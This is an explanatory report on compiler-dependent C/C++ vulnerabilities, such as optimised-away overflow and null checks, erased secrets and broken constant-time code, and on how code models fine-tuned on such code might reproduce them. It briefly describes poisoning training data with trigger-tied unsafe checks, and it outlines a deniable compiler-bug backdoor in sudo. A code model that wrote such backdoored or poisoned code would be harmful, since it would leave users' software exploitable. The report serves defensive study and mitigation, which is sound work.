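# Code models that learn compiler-dependent vulnerabilities from fine-tuning data

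## How source code, compilers and fine-tuning interact

Programmers write software as source code, which a compiler translates into instructions a processor can run. Some C and C++ code looks secure in the source but becomes vulnerable when compiled, either because the compiler removes a security check, as the language rules allow, or because the compiler has a bug. Language models now write much C and C++, and companies often adapt them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. If that dataset contains code of this kind, the model might learn to write more of it. No published study appears to have tested this directly by fine-tuning a model on such code and then examining the compiled programs. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of compilers, experiments with other kinds of insecure code, and measurements of what models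 write.

### An overflow check that disappears

Suppose a C programmer wants to add 10 to a number `x` that comes from a user, and wants the program to stop if the sum is too large to store. Many programmers would write this:

```c
if (x + 10 < x)
    abort();
```

On most machines, a C `int` has 32 bits and can hold values up to 2,147,483,647 (`INT_MAX`). If `x` is 2,147,483,640, adding 10 gives 2,147,483,650, which does not fit. The processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which here means subtracting 2³², so the stored result is −2,147,483,646. This is smaller than `x`, so the check detects the overflow and the program stops. A program compiled without optimisation typically behaves this way.

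With optimisation on, the compiler usually removes the check. Oh and Kim (2026), in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, trace the steps on a nearly identical function. The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume that a signed addition (one on a type that can hold negative numbers) never overflows. `x + 10` is then always larger than `x`, so the condition is always false and the call to `abort` can never run. Dead-code elimination, a routine clean-up step, deletes the call. If the addition does overflow, the program carries on with a large negative number where the programmer expected a large positive one. If it uses that number as a length or an array position, an attacker who controls `x` may be able to corrupt memory.

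The deletion matters for only ten of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of `x`, those from 2,147,483,638 to 2,147,483,647. A tester who does not try values near the maximum will almost certainly miss them.

### What the compiler does and what it may assume

D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, divide a compiler's work into four phases. The compiler first reads the text and builds a tree that represents its structure. It then checks the tree against the rules of the language, for example that types match. Next it works on an intermediate representation, a simpler internal form of the program, which it analyses and rewrites many times. Finally it generates machine code. Most optimisation happens in the third phase, where the compiler looks for redundant computations, or code that can never run, and rewrites the program to be faster or smaller.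 By then the overflow check is just an addition, a comparison and a branch, and the intermediate representation doesn't record that the branch was there for security.

The optimisation level sets how far this rewriting goes. GCC, a widely used open-source C compiler, defaults to `-O0`, which disables most optimisation so that compilation is quick and a debugger shows what the programmer expects (*Options That Control Optimization*, GCC manual). `-O1` turns on optimisations that add little compilation time, `-O2` adds nearly all those that do not trade program size for speed, and `-O3` adds more, many of them for loops. Released software mostly uses `-O2`, but programmers often develop and debug at low levels, where, as Svoboda points out in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, these bugs tend not to show up. The released build may therefore lack the check even though the tested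 build had it.

Compiling at `-O0` doesn't guarantee that a check will survive either. In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013) tested the check `x + 100 < x` on twelve C compilers. In the newest versions tested, eight of the twelve deleted it. GCC did so from `-O2`, Clang from `-O1`, and the compilers from Texas Instruments and Wind River even at `-O0`. Clang's 2009 release had kept the check at every level. These versions are long out of date, so the results don't show how any particular compiler behaves today. They do show that the security of an unchanged line of source can depend on the compiler and its version, and can disappear with an upgrade.

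Compilers can do all this because of undefined behaviour, which the C standard defines as behaviour "for which this document imposes no requirements". C has a separate category for results that vary between machines, called implementation-defined behaviour, where each compiler must choose a result and document it.

Svoboda, whose draft comes from a study group of the C standards committee, gives several reasons why a language standard would leave some behavior undefined. Detecting errors such as out-of-bounds writes would slow every array access. Leaving cases open keeps the language simple to implement and lets compilers add their own extensions. Some platforms had also already made incompatible choices that existing programs relied on. For signed overflow, Popescu and Lopes (2025), in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, explain that C's designers wanted an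 addition to become a single instruction on every processor of the day, and those processors did not all represent negative numbers in the same way. Modern processors do, so that reason mostly no longer applies. Meanwhile, compiler developers found another use for the rule. If the compiler can assume that a loop counter never overflows, it can store the counter in a wider register and skip a conversion on every pass, which speeds up a simple loop by as much as 40% on some processors.

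Gains over whole programs are much smaller. Popescu and Lopes modified LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, so that they could switch off 18 separate ways of exploiting undefined behaviour. They tested 24 real programs and found that exploiting it brought minimal end-to-end benefits. This weakens the performance argument for deleting such checks, at least in the programs they tested, but compilers are still allowed to delete them.

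According to Wang and colleagues, a compiler may replace one version of a program with another if, for every input, either both versions give the same result without undefined behaviour, or the original runs into undefined behaviour, in which case the replacement may do anything. Deleting the overflow check meets this condition because the check has no effect for all but ten values of `x`, and for those ten the original program overflows.

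### Writing the check safely

The repair is to test the input before adding anything:

```c
if (x > INT_MAX - 10)
    abort();
```

The right-hand side is 2,147,483,637, so no step can overflow and the compiler is not allowed to remove the test. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University recommends the general form of this comparison in its secure coding rules for C. It also suggests `ckd_add`, new in the 2023 C standard (C23), which performs the addition and reports whether it overflowed.

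Programmers had reasons for preferring the unsafe form. In the bug report *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*, felix-gcc (2007) objected that the `INT_MAX` version works only if the author knows the variable's exact type, which the old check did not require. This objection has some merit. If `x` is an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative, C defines overflow as wrapping around, so `if (x + 10 < x)` is a good check. Whether the line is safe therefore depends on the declaration of `x`, which may be many lines away or in another file.

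Whether a function is safe can also depend on the build settings. GCC's `-fwrapv` option makes signed arithmetic wrap, and according to GNU's C manual, such options apply to each module separately. A function that is safe because its project is built with `-fwrapv` loses that protection when somebody copies it into a project built without the option. A model trained on the function's text would have no information about this difference unless the training data also included the build files.

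### Lawful removal and compiler error

In the overflow example, the compiler follows the rules. Xu, Lu and colleagues, in *Silent Bugs Matter*, call the result a compiler-introduced security bug and set conditions for it: the code has no security problem when it runs without optimisation, optimisation creates one, the programmer has not misused any language keyword, and the optimisation is formally correct. Undefined behaviour often causes these bugs, but they can also occur without it. D'Silva and colleagues give the example of a function that overwrites a secret key with zeros before returning. Nothing reads the variable afterwards, so the compiler may remove the overwrite as unnecessary, which leaves the key in memory. Every statement in that function has a well-defined meaning, but the language does not specify what remains in memory.

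A miscompilation, by contrast, is a compiler error. The source is valid and its behaviour is defined by the language standard, but the compiled program does something else. Popescu and Lopes found two such errors in LLVM while taking their measurements. In one, the part of the optimiser that combines several loop steps into one produced memory writes that ignored the original program's alignment rules (constraints on which addresses data may occupy). Such an error becomes a vulnerability when it affects code that protects something, such as a bounds check.

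It is sometimes unclear whether a compiler's removal of code is permitted or is a bug. According to GNU's *Signed Overflow Examples*, undefined behaviour can take effect even before the overflow happens. The C committee's study group holds that a program must first reach the undefined operation, and Svoboda notes that compiler developers have generally treated it as a bug when earlier visible effects, such as printed output, are suppressed. C23 added a non-binding explanatory note to that effect.

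"Compiler-dependent idiom" is a convenient name for a recurring way of writing code whose security depends on what the compiler does with it. The term covers both causes, but the difference between them still matters in practice for a model that writes code. A check that compilers may lawfully delete is dangerous across many compilers and for many years, and the fix is better source code. Code that triggers a miscompilation is correct C and harmful only with the affected compiler versions, so the fix is normally to change the compiler. If a model reproduced such code, a careful reviewer ought to accept it.

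### How such code could reach a model

Training a code model starts with pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text, including public source code, split it into short pieces called tokens, and adjust the model's numerical parameters so that it better predicts each token from the ones before it. The quantity they reduce is

−Σ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens),

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning often repeats the same calculation on a much smaller dataset, such as a company's own code or a set of requests with model answers. Other forms of fine-tuning score whole answers, for instance by running tests on the generated program or by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

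When a model is trained only to predict text, no compiler is involved, and the unsafe check counts as a correct answer wherever it appears in the data. Training that scores code by running tests does involve a compiler, but the safe and unsafe checks get the same score if the tests include none of the ten critical values.

Old public code is probably the largest source of these idioms. GNU explains that programs relying on wraparound broke the standard but used to work because compilers of the time did not optimise in ways that exposed the problem. When compilers changed, they often gave no warning. CERT/CC's *C compilers may silently discard some wraparound checks* (2008) reported this for a similar check on memory addresses. Wang and colleagues estimated that 40% (about 3,400) of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ in one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, held code that a compiler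 could discard because of undefined behaviour. The estimate dates from 2013, covers several kinds of check besides overflow, and counts packages with even a single instance. It shows that the idioms were common in the kind of code that models learn from, but it does not measure how common they are in any current dataset.

Bug trackers and compiler test suites are a smaller but more concentrated source. The page with felix-gcc's report contains the unsafe check, a long and angry defence of it, and two rewrites by the GCC developer Richard Biener. GCC's maintainers closed the report as "INVALID", which Xu and colleagues found to be the usual label for such cases. The label means that the compiler has no bug, and anyone building a dataset who applied it to the code instead would mistake unsafe code for safe code. Xu and colleagues also published test cases for all the bug types they could reproduce,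 and suggest using them to teach students and junior analysts. Even secure coding guides print the idiom. SEI lists `if (i + 1 <= i)` as an example to avoid, and a scraper that kept the code but dropped the heading would lose the warning. Programs that trigger miscompilations enter the data in a similar way, because compiler developers commonly keep the program that exposed an error as a permanent test.

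User feedback is a less visible route. If a developer accepts a suggestion containing an unsafe overflow check, and the code compiles and passes its tests in a debug build, the company that runs the model may later train on it as a successful example. An attacker could also add such checks to the training data deliberately. They might survive inspection because an overflow check looks like a sign of careful work. The attacker could also tie the idiom to a trigger, a feature of the prompt that switches the behaviour on, so that the model seldom produces it in ordinary use.

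The evidence for these routes is uneven. Compiler-dependent idioms have been found in public code, bug trackers and coding guides, and it would be surprising if large training sets contained none of them. For feedback and poisoning, the compiler studies show only that the idioms have the properties that would let them enter by those routes.

The first open question is empirical: whether a model fine-tuned on compiler-dependent idioms writes them more often in programs that are vulnerable once compiled. Counting suspicious lines in the source cannot answer this, because the same line is sound if `x` is unsigned or the program is compiled with `-fwrapv`. The second question is how to detect the problem, which could mean finding the missing check in the compiled program or tracing the idiom back to the model and its training data. The third is who is responsible. The 2007 dispute involved only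 people who wrote code and people who wrote a compiler, and they could not agree on whose fault it was. With a fine-tuned model, the people who chose the data, supplied the model or accepted its suggestion could also be responsible.

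## Documented cases of safe-looking code compiled into vulnerable programs

Overflow checks are only one kind of code that compilers can make vulnerable. To find others, Xu and colleagues searched through problems that programmers had already run into. Programmers who hit such a bug usually either complain to the compiler's developers or change their own code, so the team started from about 10,800 reports in the GCC and LLVM bug trackers and nearly a million changes to the Linux kernel. Filtering by keywords and report categories left 4,827 candidates, and about 1,500 hours of manual work on those yielded 122 confirmed bugs. Counting bugs with the same cause and effect as one type gives 48 types, of which the team reproduced 34. (The paper's conclusion gives 68 types, but its table gives 48, and 68 is the number of bugs that came from the compiler trackers.)

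| What the compiler does | Bugs | Share | From compiler trackers | From Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes security-related code | 60 | 49% | 50 | 10 |
| Reorders code whose order matters for security | 10 | 8% | 4 | 6 |
| Adds insecure instructions | 25 | 20% | 12 | 13 |
| Leaves sensitive data in memory too long or in the wrong place | 21 | 17% | 2 | 19 |
| Breaks timing guarantees | 5 | 4% | 0 | 5 |
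| Causes insecure side effects inside the processor | 1 | 1% | 0 | 1 |

In the first three groups, which hold 78% of the bugs, the compiler makes an assumption that conflicts with something the code relies on. Most often it assumes that undefined behaviour never occurs. In one case that involved a different assumption, the program tested for a zero divisor and, if it found one, called an error function that never returns. GCC assumed that the function would return and the division after it would always run, so on one type of processor it moved the division ahead of the test. The program then crashed when the divisor was zero. In the last three groups, the programmer wanted something that the C language does not describe, such as a limit on how long a secret stays in memory.

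Xu and colleagues also found that 49.2% of the 122 bugs cause crashes, 20.5% make the system hang, 20.5% leak information and 9.8% let an attacker bypass a security check. The crashes and hangs, about 70% of the total, are serious for an operating system but usually less useful to an attacker than a leaked key.

A few cases fit the definition loosely. In one, the programmer tests whether an 8-bit number has reached its maximum of 255 by adding 1 and checking for zero. C converts the number to a wider type before adding, so the result is 256 and the test fails. The language requires this conversion, so the code is insecure even when compiled without optimisation.

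### The null check in the Linux tun driver

The most famous deleted check was in the Linux kernel's `tun` driver, which provides virtual network connections. Simplified, the code was:

```c
sk = tun->sk;     /* read through the pointer */
if (!tun)         /* then test whether it is null */
    return POLLERR;
```

Here `tun` is a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. A null pointer, normally represented by address zero, points to nothing. The first line reads through `tun`, and the second tests whether it is null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so GCC may assume that `tun` is not null if the first line runs at all. GCC therefore treats the condition on the second line as always false and deletes the test and the error return.

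By itself the misplaced read was a minor bug. The kernel normally forbids access to address zero, so a null `tun` would have ended the current process at the first line. But as Wang and colleagues explain, an attacker could sometimes make address zero accessible, and the read would then succeed. The test on the next line would still have made the function return an error, but with the test removed, the function carried on and wrote to an address that it derived from `tun`. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), an entry in a public vulnerability database, local users could gain extra privileges this way on kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 if the kernel was built without `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, a GCC option that preserves such tests.

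Nobody seems to have planned this vulnerability. Cuoq (2013) points out in *Attack by Compiler* that GCC already had the optimisation when attackers needed it. Other compilers had it too. In 2013, Wang and colleagues tested twelve compilers and found that four deleted a null test that followed a read, while eight deleted the overflow check.

The `tun` code is a borderline example of safe-looking code, because a careful reviewer could have noticed that the two lines were in the wrong order. *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection of 280 cases, puts 25 of them in a separate class for bugs of this sort, where compilation makes an existing source error worse. Xu and colleagues found a clearer example in GCC's bug tracker. On some embedded devices, address zero is ordinary readable memory, so the early read is harmless and the test after it works until the optimiser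 removes it.

### The memset that should have erased a secret

The problem in the secret-key example from D'Silva and colleagues, which involves no undefined behaviour, also occurred in Linux. A function in the Linux random number generator held sensitive data in a local variable called `hash` and called the standard function `memset` to overwrite it with zeros before returning. The compiler has built-in support for `memset` and treats the call as an ordinary write to `hash`, so it can delete the call because nothing reads the variable afterwards. This optimisation is called dead store elimination. An attacker may then recover the old value through a memory dump or another bug that exposes memory.

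Linux developers replaced the call with `memzero_explicit`, a function meant to survive optimisation. They later had to repair it twice, once because of an optimisation in GCC and once for Clang. Programmers elsewhere have invented their own ways to stop compilers from removing such writes, and Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues surveyed these techniques in *Dead store elimination (still) considered harmful*. Public code therefore contains several versions of the fix, and a model could learn one that no longer works.

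D'Silva and colleagues use the term "correctness-security gap" for cases where an optimisation preserves what a program computes but breaks a security guarantee in the source. Dead store elimination can do this even though researchers have formally proved it correct, because of what the proofs count as a difference between two programs. Two programs are observationally equivalent if they can produce the same sequences of observations, which depends on what the observer can see. For example, one program sets x = 5 and then y = x + 1, while another sets x = 3 and then y = x + 3. An observer who sees only the final value of y gets 6 from both and cannot tell them apart, but an observer who also sees x can.

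Compiler proofs use an idealised machine in which a function's local variables are gone once it returns. Deleting the overwrite makes no observable difference on that machine, but on a real one the secret is still in memory, where an attacker who can read memory can find it. D'Silva and colleagues suggest repeating the proofs with more realistic machine models to show which optimisations are unsafe against which attackers.

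The same gap affects other standard optimisations. Inlining, for example, copies a function's body into the code that calls it, which avoids the overhead of a call. If the function handled a password, the variable holding the password now belongs to the caller and may stay in memory for as long as the caller runs, even though an audit of the original function would have found nothing wrong.

### Timing guarantees in cryptographic code

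Cryptographic code has to protect a secret key from attackers who can measure how long operations take or which parts of memory the processor uses. Programmers therefore write "constant-time" code, in which neither the path through the program nor the memory addresses depend on the secret. Suppose a program must choose `x` if a secret bit is 1 and `y` if it is 0. An `if` statement would take different paths in the two cases, so programmers use arithmetic:

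```c
uint32_t mask = 0 - bit;
result = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

If `bit` is 1, the unsigned subtraction wraps around and sets `mask` to 32 ones. A bitwise AND with `mask` then leaves `x` unchanged, and an AND with the inverted mask turns `y` into zero, so the result is `x`. If `bit` is 0, `mask` is all zeros and the result is `y`. The processor carries out the same steps in both cases.

*Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) traced how LLVM undoes this. A part of the optimiser that simplifies arithmetic recognises that the expression picks one of two values, and replaces it with a `select` instruction in the intermediate representation. The code generator then implements `select` for the target processor. On common 64-bit PC processors, it sometimes uses an instruction that chooses without branching. On RISC-V and older 32-bit PC processors, it may produce a branch, which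 the programmer was trying to avoid. On some ARM processors, LLVM instead computed the address of the chosen value and loaded from there, so the memory access depended on the secret. All of this occurred in HACL*, a library whose developers had formally verified that the source code was free of such leaks.

To see how widespread the problem was, Schneider and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, for six processor types and at seven optimisation levels. They ran the binaries in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the traces. Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled successfully, 7.5% contained at least one branch that depended on the secret, and 6.4% contained at least one memory access that did. These figures exclude problems already in the source. Five of the eight libraries had issues. Less common processors and newer compilers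 produced more issues, and a few appeared even at `-O0`.

The percentages describe the combinations that the team chose to build, many of which few people use, and some of the leaks may be impossible to exploit. But the team ran each program only eight times, so it probably missed some leaks. The fragility of the safe versions seems more important for code models. One widely copied routine that uses masks compiled safely with every compiler tested, but compilers reintroduced the leak after the team made small, harmless-looking edits, such as moving the mask selection into its own function. A model could therefore make a safe routine unsafe by paraphrasing it, even if its training data contained no unsafe examples.

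A related problem affects programs that check a secret code, which should take equally long for every wrong guess. If the program stops at the first wrong byte, an attacker who can measure the time precisely can work out the bytes one at a time. For a 16-byte code, this reduces the worst case from 256¹⁶ guesses to 16 × 256 = 4,096. Xu and colleagues describe a case where the compiler made Linux's comparison function stop early. Kernel developers first worked around it by changing the optimisation setting, then later revised the fix because a future compiler might add the same optimisation at that setting.

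Cuoq considered the usual constant-time comparison, which examines every byte and collects the differences in one variable. Once every relevant bit of that variable is set, the rest of the loop cannot change it, so C allows a compiler to exit the loop early. In 2013, Cuoq knew of no attack based on this but expected one eventually.

### How common such code is in public repositories

A model can learn these idioms only if its training data contains them, and the best evidence on how common they are still comes from Wang and colleagues. They built STACK, a static analysis tool that simplifies each piece of code twice, first without assuming that undefined behaviour never occurs and then with that assumption. STACK reports code that disappears or changes only the second time, because the language standard allows a compiler to do the same.

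Between July 2012 and March 2013, the team ran STACK on operating systems, databases, video software and security libraries, and sent patches to the developers, who confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs. The Linux kernel had 32 of them, and the video libraries FFmpeg and Libav had 21. Null pointers were involved in 44 of the bugs, overflowing pointers in 29, and signed integer overflow in 23. The idioms therefore occur in mature, widely used programs as well as in beginners' code.

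The team also ran STACK on the Debian packages used for the 40% estimate. It found at least one instance in 3,471 of the 8,575 packages with C or C++ code. Reports involving null pointers appeared in 2,800 packages (33%). Signed overflow, as in the first example's check, appeared in reports for 780 packages (9%), and pointer overflow in reports for 614 (7%).

A report from STACK does not always mean a vulnerability. For Postgres, a widely used database, the team sorted all 68 reports by hand:

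- Developers fixed nine after the team showed how to crash the server.
- Compilers from Intel or PathScale deleted another 29 of the checks.
- None of the compilers tested deleted a further 26, though a future compiler might. Wang and colleagues call these "time bombs".
- The remaining four were harmless redundant code.

The developers of Kerberos, a network login system, confirmed all 11 reports, and one of the bugs could be exploited remotely. Wang and colleagues did not sort the roughly 72,000 Debian reports in the same way, so the share that was dangerous is unknown.

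STACK also missed three of the ten known examples that the team collected as a test. Since it looks only for undefined behaviour, it cannot find erased `memset` calls or broken timing guarantees, and there is no comparable survey of those. The Debian figures overstate the number of dangerous checks and leave out these other problems. Even so, they make it very likely that a large collection of public C code from that period contains thousands of these idioms. Developers have since fixed some of them, but old copies and forks often stay online.

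Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026), in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, rebuilt a Linux desktop with a sanitizer, which reports undefined behaviour as a program runs. They then performed 59 everyday tasks, such as opening a calculator or watching a video. At least one warning appeared in 36 of the tasks, with 10,914 distinct warnings overall. About 98% came from a single graphics library, Mesa, and most concerned an internal C++ table rather than anything like the checks discussed here. They did not verify which warnings were real, and had to leave out Firefox and LibreOffice, which would not build with the sanitizer.

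Signed overflow was rare in the study's results. This is weak evidence of how common unsafe overflow checks are, because such a check overflows only when the input is near the limit, and ordinary desktop use rarely produces such inputs. The study does show that undefined behaviour is still common in current software, built in this case with a 2025 version of GCC. The 2013 survey remains the better guide to the number of unsafe checks in source code.

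### A backdoor that depends on a compiler bug

In the cases so far, the compiler mostly followed the language's rules. Miscompilations, in which the compiler breaks those rules, can have similar effects. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) reports preliminary experiments that found five developer-confirmed errors, three in GCC and two in LLVM. In one of them, GCC wrongly removed the run-time detection of a multiplication overflow at `-O2`. Pradhan and colleagues include a case in which the programmer enabled automatic array bounds checks, but Clang omitted one when the program computed the address first and read from it afterwards.

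In 2015, Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr showed in *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs* how an attacker could deliberately exploit a compiler bug. They chose `sudo`, which lets approved users run commands as the administrator, and a bug in Clang 3.3 that somebody else had already reported. The bug made the compiler miscalculate one unusual form of arithmetic. They added arithmetic of this form to `sudo` in a small change disguised as an improvement to its debugging messages. When they built the program with Clang 3.3, it compiled without warnings and passed all its tests, but any user could become administrator. When they built the same source with a later Clang or with GCC, `sudo` correctly refused unapproved users.

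The team also used a formal verification tool to prove that the original and modified source code were equivalent. A reviewer could object that the change was needlessly complicated, but could not find a security flaw in the source, because under the rules of C it had none. Tests would reveal the problem only if they were run on a program built with the affected compiler and checked that an unapproved user was refused. In the `tun` case, by contrast, a reviewer who knew the C standard well could have found the error by reading the source.

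The `sudo` example shows that such code can exist in a real security program, but it is weak evidence that it occurs by accident. Bauer and colleagues do not believe that compiler bugs often make software insecure in the wild, since compilers translate most code correctly and most code is not security-critical. Their example supports this view, because every operation in the reported test case seemed necessary to trigger the error. They needed either to find very similar code in `sudo` or to invent a reason for adding some, and they chose to add it. The backdoor also becomes useless once people stop using Clang 3.3. Deliberate use is harder to assess. In *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors*, Regehr did not know whether anyone was attempting such attacks and guessed that most instances, if any exist, would never be discovered.

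### Why the collections do not give rates

Collections of bug reports cannot be used to calculate how often programs are vulnerable, because the total number of programs is unknown. Xu and colleagues confirmed 122 bugs among 4,827 candidates, or 2.5%, but the candidates were reports and code changes that matched certain filters, so this is not the share of ordinary programs that are vulnerable. A bug could enter the collection only if somebody noticed it and traced it to the compiler, which is difficult when the program works normally and only a protection is missing.

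The relative frequency of the mechanisms also depends on where the bugs were collected. Deleted code makes up 74% of the bugs from the compiler trackers but only 19% of those from Linux. Sensitive data left in memory accounts for 3% of the compiler-tracker bugs and 35% of the Linux bugs. Xu and colleagues suspect that programmers already know about this second problem and therefore do not report it to compiler developers. Bugs collected from web browsers or embedded devices might show yet another distribution.

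The newer collection by Pradhan and colleagues is larger, but it doesn't show that the problem has grown. They reviewed 429 C programs from the GCC and LLVM trackers and classified 280 as security bugs. Their definition is wider than that of Xu and colleagues, covering compiler errors as well as lawful optimisations, and many of the programs come from the same bug reports. They selected the programs using a keyword score and a language model that screened the reports, and they state that the collection can't be used to estimate prevalence. Two reviewers labelled the programs independently and disagreed on 14% of them, even though they had the source, the intermediate representation and often the original report.

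Estimating how much of this code a particular model has seen would require searching its training data for the idioms and compiling the matches with current compilers. The Debian survey is the closest existing work, but it is thirteen years old.

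## Why a model trained on such code might reproduce it

A company's fine-tuning data might contain many overflow checks, some in the safe form and some in the form that compilers delete. The argument that a model would learn the unsafe form starts from the loss that training reduces, which is the sum of −log p(token). The loss depends only on the text and the model's probabilities, so it does not change when a compiler upgrade turns a working check into a vulnerability. A comment or build file that mentions the compiler is only more text to predict.

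### Matching the frequencies in the data

In the earlier example, both versions of the check begin with `if (x`. The unsafe one continues with `+ 10 < x` and the safe one with `> INT_MAX - 10`. Let q be the probability that the model continues with the unsafe form. If 60% of the checks in the data are unsafe, and nothing earlier in the text helps to predict which form comes next, the average loss at this point is

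L(q) = −[0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)].

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6, where the loss is about 0.67. A model that wrote the unsafe form 10% of the time would have a loss of about 1.42, so training would push it to write unsafe checks more often.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. If a model gives some group of texts too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. The paper also notes that models copy factual errors from their training data. For code, the review *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) found ten papers that associate vulnerable training examples with insecure output.

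A real model could write unsafe checks at a rate far from 60%. Suppose half the checks in the training data come from old drivers, where 90% are unsafe, and half from newer code, where 30% are. A model that can tell the two apart lowers its loss further by matching each rate separately, and would then write mostly unsafe checks for anyone maintaining an old driver. A coding tool that always takes the most likely continuation would also change the rate, writing the unsafe check every time if the learned rate is 60% and never if it is 40%. A short fine-tuning run may also stop long before the loss reaches its minimum, which would leave the model closer to its original rate.

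Even a low rate can matter in a large program. If each check has a 2% chance of being unsafe and the checks are independent, the chance that a program with 50 checks contains at least one unsafe check is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The checks are probably not independent, because models tend to continue in the style of the code already in a file. If the 50 checks are spread evenly over ten files, and each file is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe check falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The average number of unsafe checks is still one, but they now occur in groups of five. An unsafe check is exploitable only if an attacker can also control the value.

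### Copying a line, an idiom or a tendency

The loss argument leaves open what exactly the model learns. It might memorise particular lines and reproduce them word for word. It might learn the idiom, meaning the general pattern of adding to a number and testing whether the result got smaller. Or it might acquire a general disposition to write insecure code, of which the overflow check is just one example. These possibilities predict different results when something changes:

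| What the model learned | New variable names | New programming languages | New compilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular lines | Unsafe checks become much rarer | Little carries over, except to C++, where the same line is valid | Same source code; the result depends on whether the compiler deletes the check |
| The idiom | Little change | The pattern may carry over, but works correctly in Java, where integer overflow wraps around | Same source code; the result depends on whether the compiler deletes the check |
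| A general disposition | Little change, and other flaws appear too | Other flaws appear, such as unsafe database queries in Python | Many flaws are exploitable whatever the compiler |

The choice of compiler affects what the model writes only if the prompt mentions it. A further test would be to state in the prompt that the project uses `-fwrapv`. If the model then switched from the overflow check to some other flaw, it would seem to have learned something about insecurity, and not just a way of writing checks.

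There is some direct evidence that code models learn idioms from fine-tuning data, though the idiom in this case was a safe one. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, fine-tuned two code models on 14,622 C and C++ files from vulnerability fixes. One training file contained the bounds check `index >= 0 && index < bb->ninstr`, and the team found 88 similar snippets in the training data. When asked to read from an array called `ids`, a fine-tuned model wrote `index >= 0 && index < IDS_ARRAY_SIZE`, which is the same check adapted to the new program. But the fine-tuned model avoided the vulnerability in 19 of 30 attempts, compared with 16 for the original model, so the original model mostly knew the idiom already.

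*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) tests for memorisation by making small changes to a prompt and measuring how much the model's performance drops. For overflow checks, a similar test could rename the variables and change the constant while keeping the types the same.

### Why compiler errors should spread less

Code that triggers a miscompilation is probably harder for a model to reproduce than an unsafe overflow check. The overflow check needs only a signed variable and a positive number, so a model can change almost everything around it and still produce a vulnerable program. A miscompilation usually needs a particular combination of operations. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* describes a GCC error that removed overflow detection only after a multiplication was moved out of a loop. Renaming variables normally wouldn't affect such an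 error, but a model that paraphrased the code could easily lose the trigger.

A model would also have little to generalise from. The arithmetic in the `sudo` backdoor differs little from other convoluted arithmetic, except that Clang 3.3 miscompiles it. Kalai and colleagues analyse facts with no pattern linking them, such as people's birthdays, and show that a well-calibrated model will make errors about those missing from its training data. Compiler bugs are not quite as arbitrary as birthdays, but knowing one trigger is unlikely to help a model find another.

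A model could still memorise a trigger that appears many times, for example in copies of a compiler's test suite. This would cause harm only if the model wrote the trigger in security-critical code and somebody compiled that code with an affected version of the compiler. Developers usually add these tests when they fix the bug, so many of the triggers no longer work in the latest version by the time a model learns them. An attacker can avoid most of these obstacles by repeating one trigger in the training data and choosing a target known to use an old compiler. Nobody appears to have measured how common such triggers are in training data.

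### Why passing tests may not correct the idiom

After training a model on text, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score comes from unit tests, the compiled program now affects what the model learns, but the tests may still not distinguish safe checks from unsafe ones.

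The unsafe check lowers the score only if a test uses one of the ten critical values, the compiler has deleted the check, and the test detects the consequences. If the tests run on a build without optimisation, the check usually still works, so even a critical value would not reveal the problem.

If Rᵤ and Rₛ are the average scores of programs with unsafe and safe checks, a basic reinforcement learning update changes the log-odds of the unsafe form, ln[q/(1 − q)], in proportion to

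q(1 − q)(Rᵤ − Rₛ).

When the scores are equal, this is zero, so on average the tests do not correct the model. They could even make it worse, because the safe check uses `INT_MAX`, which is defined in `limits.h`, and a program that uses the name without including that header will normally not compile. The unsafe check needs no header. If 5% of otherwise correct programs with the safe check failed for this reason, Rᵤ would be 0.05 higher than Rₛ and training would favour the unsafe form.

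Equal scores also don't guarantee that the model keeps its original mix. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data, then rewarded them only for correct answers. The models quickly converged on the format of one dataset, usually the most accurate but not always the most common. In one run, a format that began at 28% of answers displaced one that began at 62%. A model trained on a single dataset settled on one style of quotation mark, though the style didn't affect the reward. One possible reason, according to *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), is that reinforcement learning updates can raise a model's confidence in general. If code models behave the same way, a 60–40 mix of checks could become almost entirely unsafe or almost entirely safe, even if no test distinguished the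 two kinds.

Several changes to the reward would help:

- **Inputs near the limits.** Tests could use values close to each type's maximum and run on optimised builds from several compilers.
- **Differential testing.** The grader could penalise programs whose optimised and unoptimised builds behave differently. It needs inputs that reveal the difference, but nobody has to specify the right answer.
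- **Sanitizers.** A sanitizer can report the overflow in `x + 10` even without optimisation, again only if a test causes it.
- **Static analysis.** This needs no test inputs, but the tool must recognise the idiom.

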